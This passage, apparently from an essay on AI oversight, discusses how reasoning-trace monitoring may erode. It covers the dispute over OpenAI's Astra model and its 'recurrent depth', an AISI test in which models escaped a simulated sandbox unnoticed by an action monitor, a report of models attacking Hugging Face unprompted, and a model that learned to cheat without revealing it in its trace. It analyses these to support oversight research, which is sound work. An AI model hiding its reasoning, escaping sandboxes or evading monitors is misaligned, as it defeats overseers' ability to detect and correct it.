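A reader who believed the trace would have wrongly predicted the model's answer. But a monitor could still have found the thought in the text, whether or not the model claimed to reject it.

It is less clear that the thought caused the answer, since the model might have given the same answer without it. One way to test this would be to restart the model many times from just before the thought, as Macar and colleagues did in their blackmail scenario.

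### The dispute over Astra

Many of the people who argued about Astra in September 2026 had agreed on the principle a year earlier. In a 2025 position paper, Korbak and colleagues called chain-of-thought monitoring promising but imperfect, warned that it may be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever were among those who endorsed the paper, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote it.

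Korbak (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, later listed four ways to lose the opportunity:

- traces drift away from readable English
- developers train directly on the traces
- other training changes the traces indirectly
- models move their reasoning out of text altogether

The reported use of recurrent depth in Astra looked to critics like the last of these. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing "one of the few redlines" in the industry. Marcus (2026), in *Red Alert*, made a similar complaint and cited the position paper. Several experts told Kahn that they were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

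Critics also had a recent example of how traces can be useful. In July 2026, several of OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face on their own initiative. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed out that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways investigators could piece together what had happened. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) makes a similar legal argument, that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability. A trace can therefore be valuable even if no monitor reads it in time to prevent the damage.

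Pachocki replied that OpenAI had limited its use of the technique to keep the reasoning legible. He expected monitoring to become harder, but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, published three days after Astra's release, gives three reasons why OpenAI's ability to rely on traces is "progressively diminishing":

- Reasoning increasingly mixes with messages to people, other AIs and tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, so it is harder to leave the reasoning alone.
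- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Improved pretraining makes models much more capable without written reasoning.

None of these requires a new architecture, and the evidence on perplexity supports the third. But OpenAI's study in November found that some architectural changes also improve reasoning without text. So Pachocki is probably right that the problem would have come anyway, though recurrent depth may still bring it sooner, as the critics say. Outsiders can't tell how much recurrent depth contributed to Astra without details OpenAI has not published.

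The position paper recommended that developers evaluate monitorability and report it, as Constantin (2026) recounts in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*. It set no limit on how far monitorability may fall, so "redline" seems too strong a word for its recommendation. The EU's code of practice makes this reporting a matter for a filing to its AI Office. OpenAI's system card for Astra reported a "substantial decrease" compared with earlier models, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The paper left open the harder question of what a developer should do after reporting such a result. OpenAI released the model and added monitoring to all of its customers' use of Astra that involves tools.

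### Falling back on actions and activations

If reasoning traces become less informative, overseers have to rely more on models' actions and internal activity. Checking actions alone seems a poor substitute for reading the reasoning. 凤凰网 describes an AISI test in which models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for models AISI had tested earlier.

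The 45% leaves out the runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, which were 64% of the total. Counting every run, it escaped unnoticed in about

$$0.36 \times 0.45 \approx 16\%.$$

AISI also tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. The trend is still bad, because monitoring actions is the only option left when a model writes no reasoning or none that is useful. In May 2026, as Taylor and colleagues recall, AISI had already warned that the foundations of AI oversight were likely to erode without effective intervention.

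Pachocki proposes combining traces with activations by training monitors that have direct access to the network. OpenAI has already started doing this. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that starts with probes on the activations, followed by a model that reviews the agent's work, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. People then respond to the findings. According to draganover, Anthropic is also discussing how to move beyond monitoring the chain of thought.

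Internal monitors also have reliability problems, and they could be as vulnerable to training pressure as traces are. If a developer penalised a model whenever a probe fired, the model might learn to misbehave in ways the probe doesn't detect, just as Baker and colleagues' model learned to cheat without writing about it.
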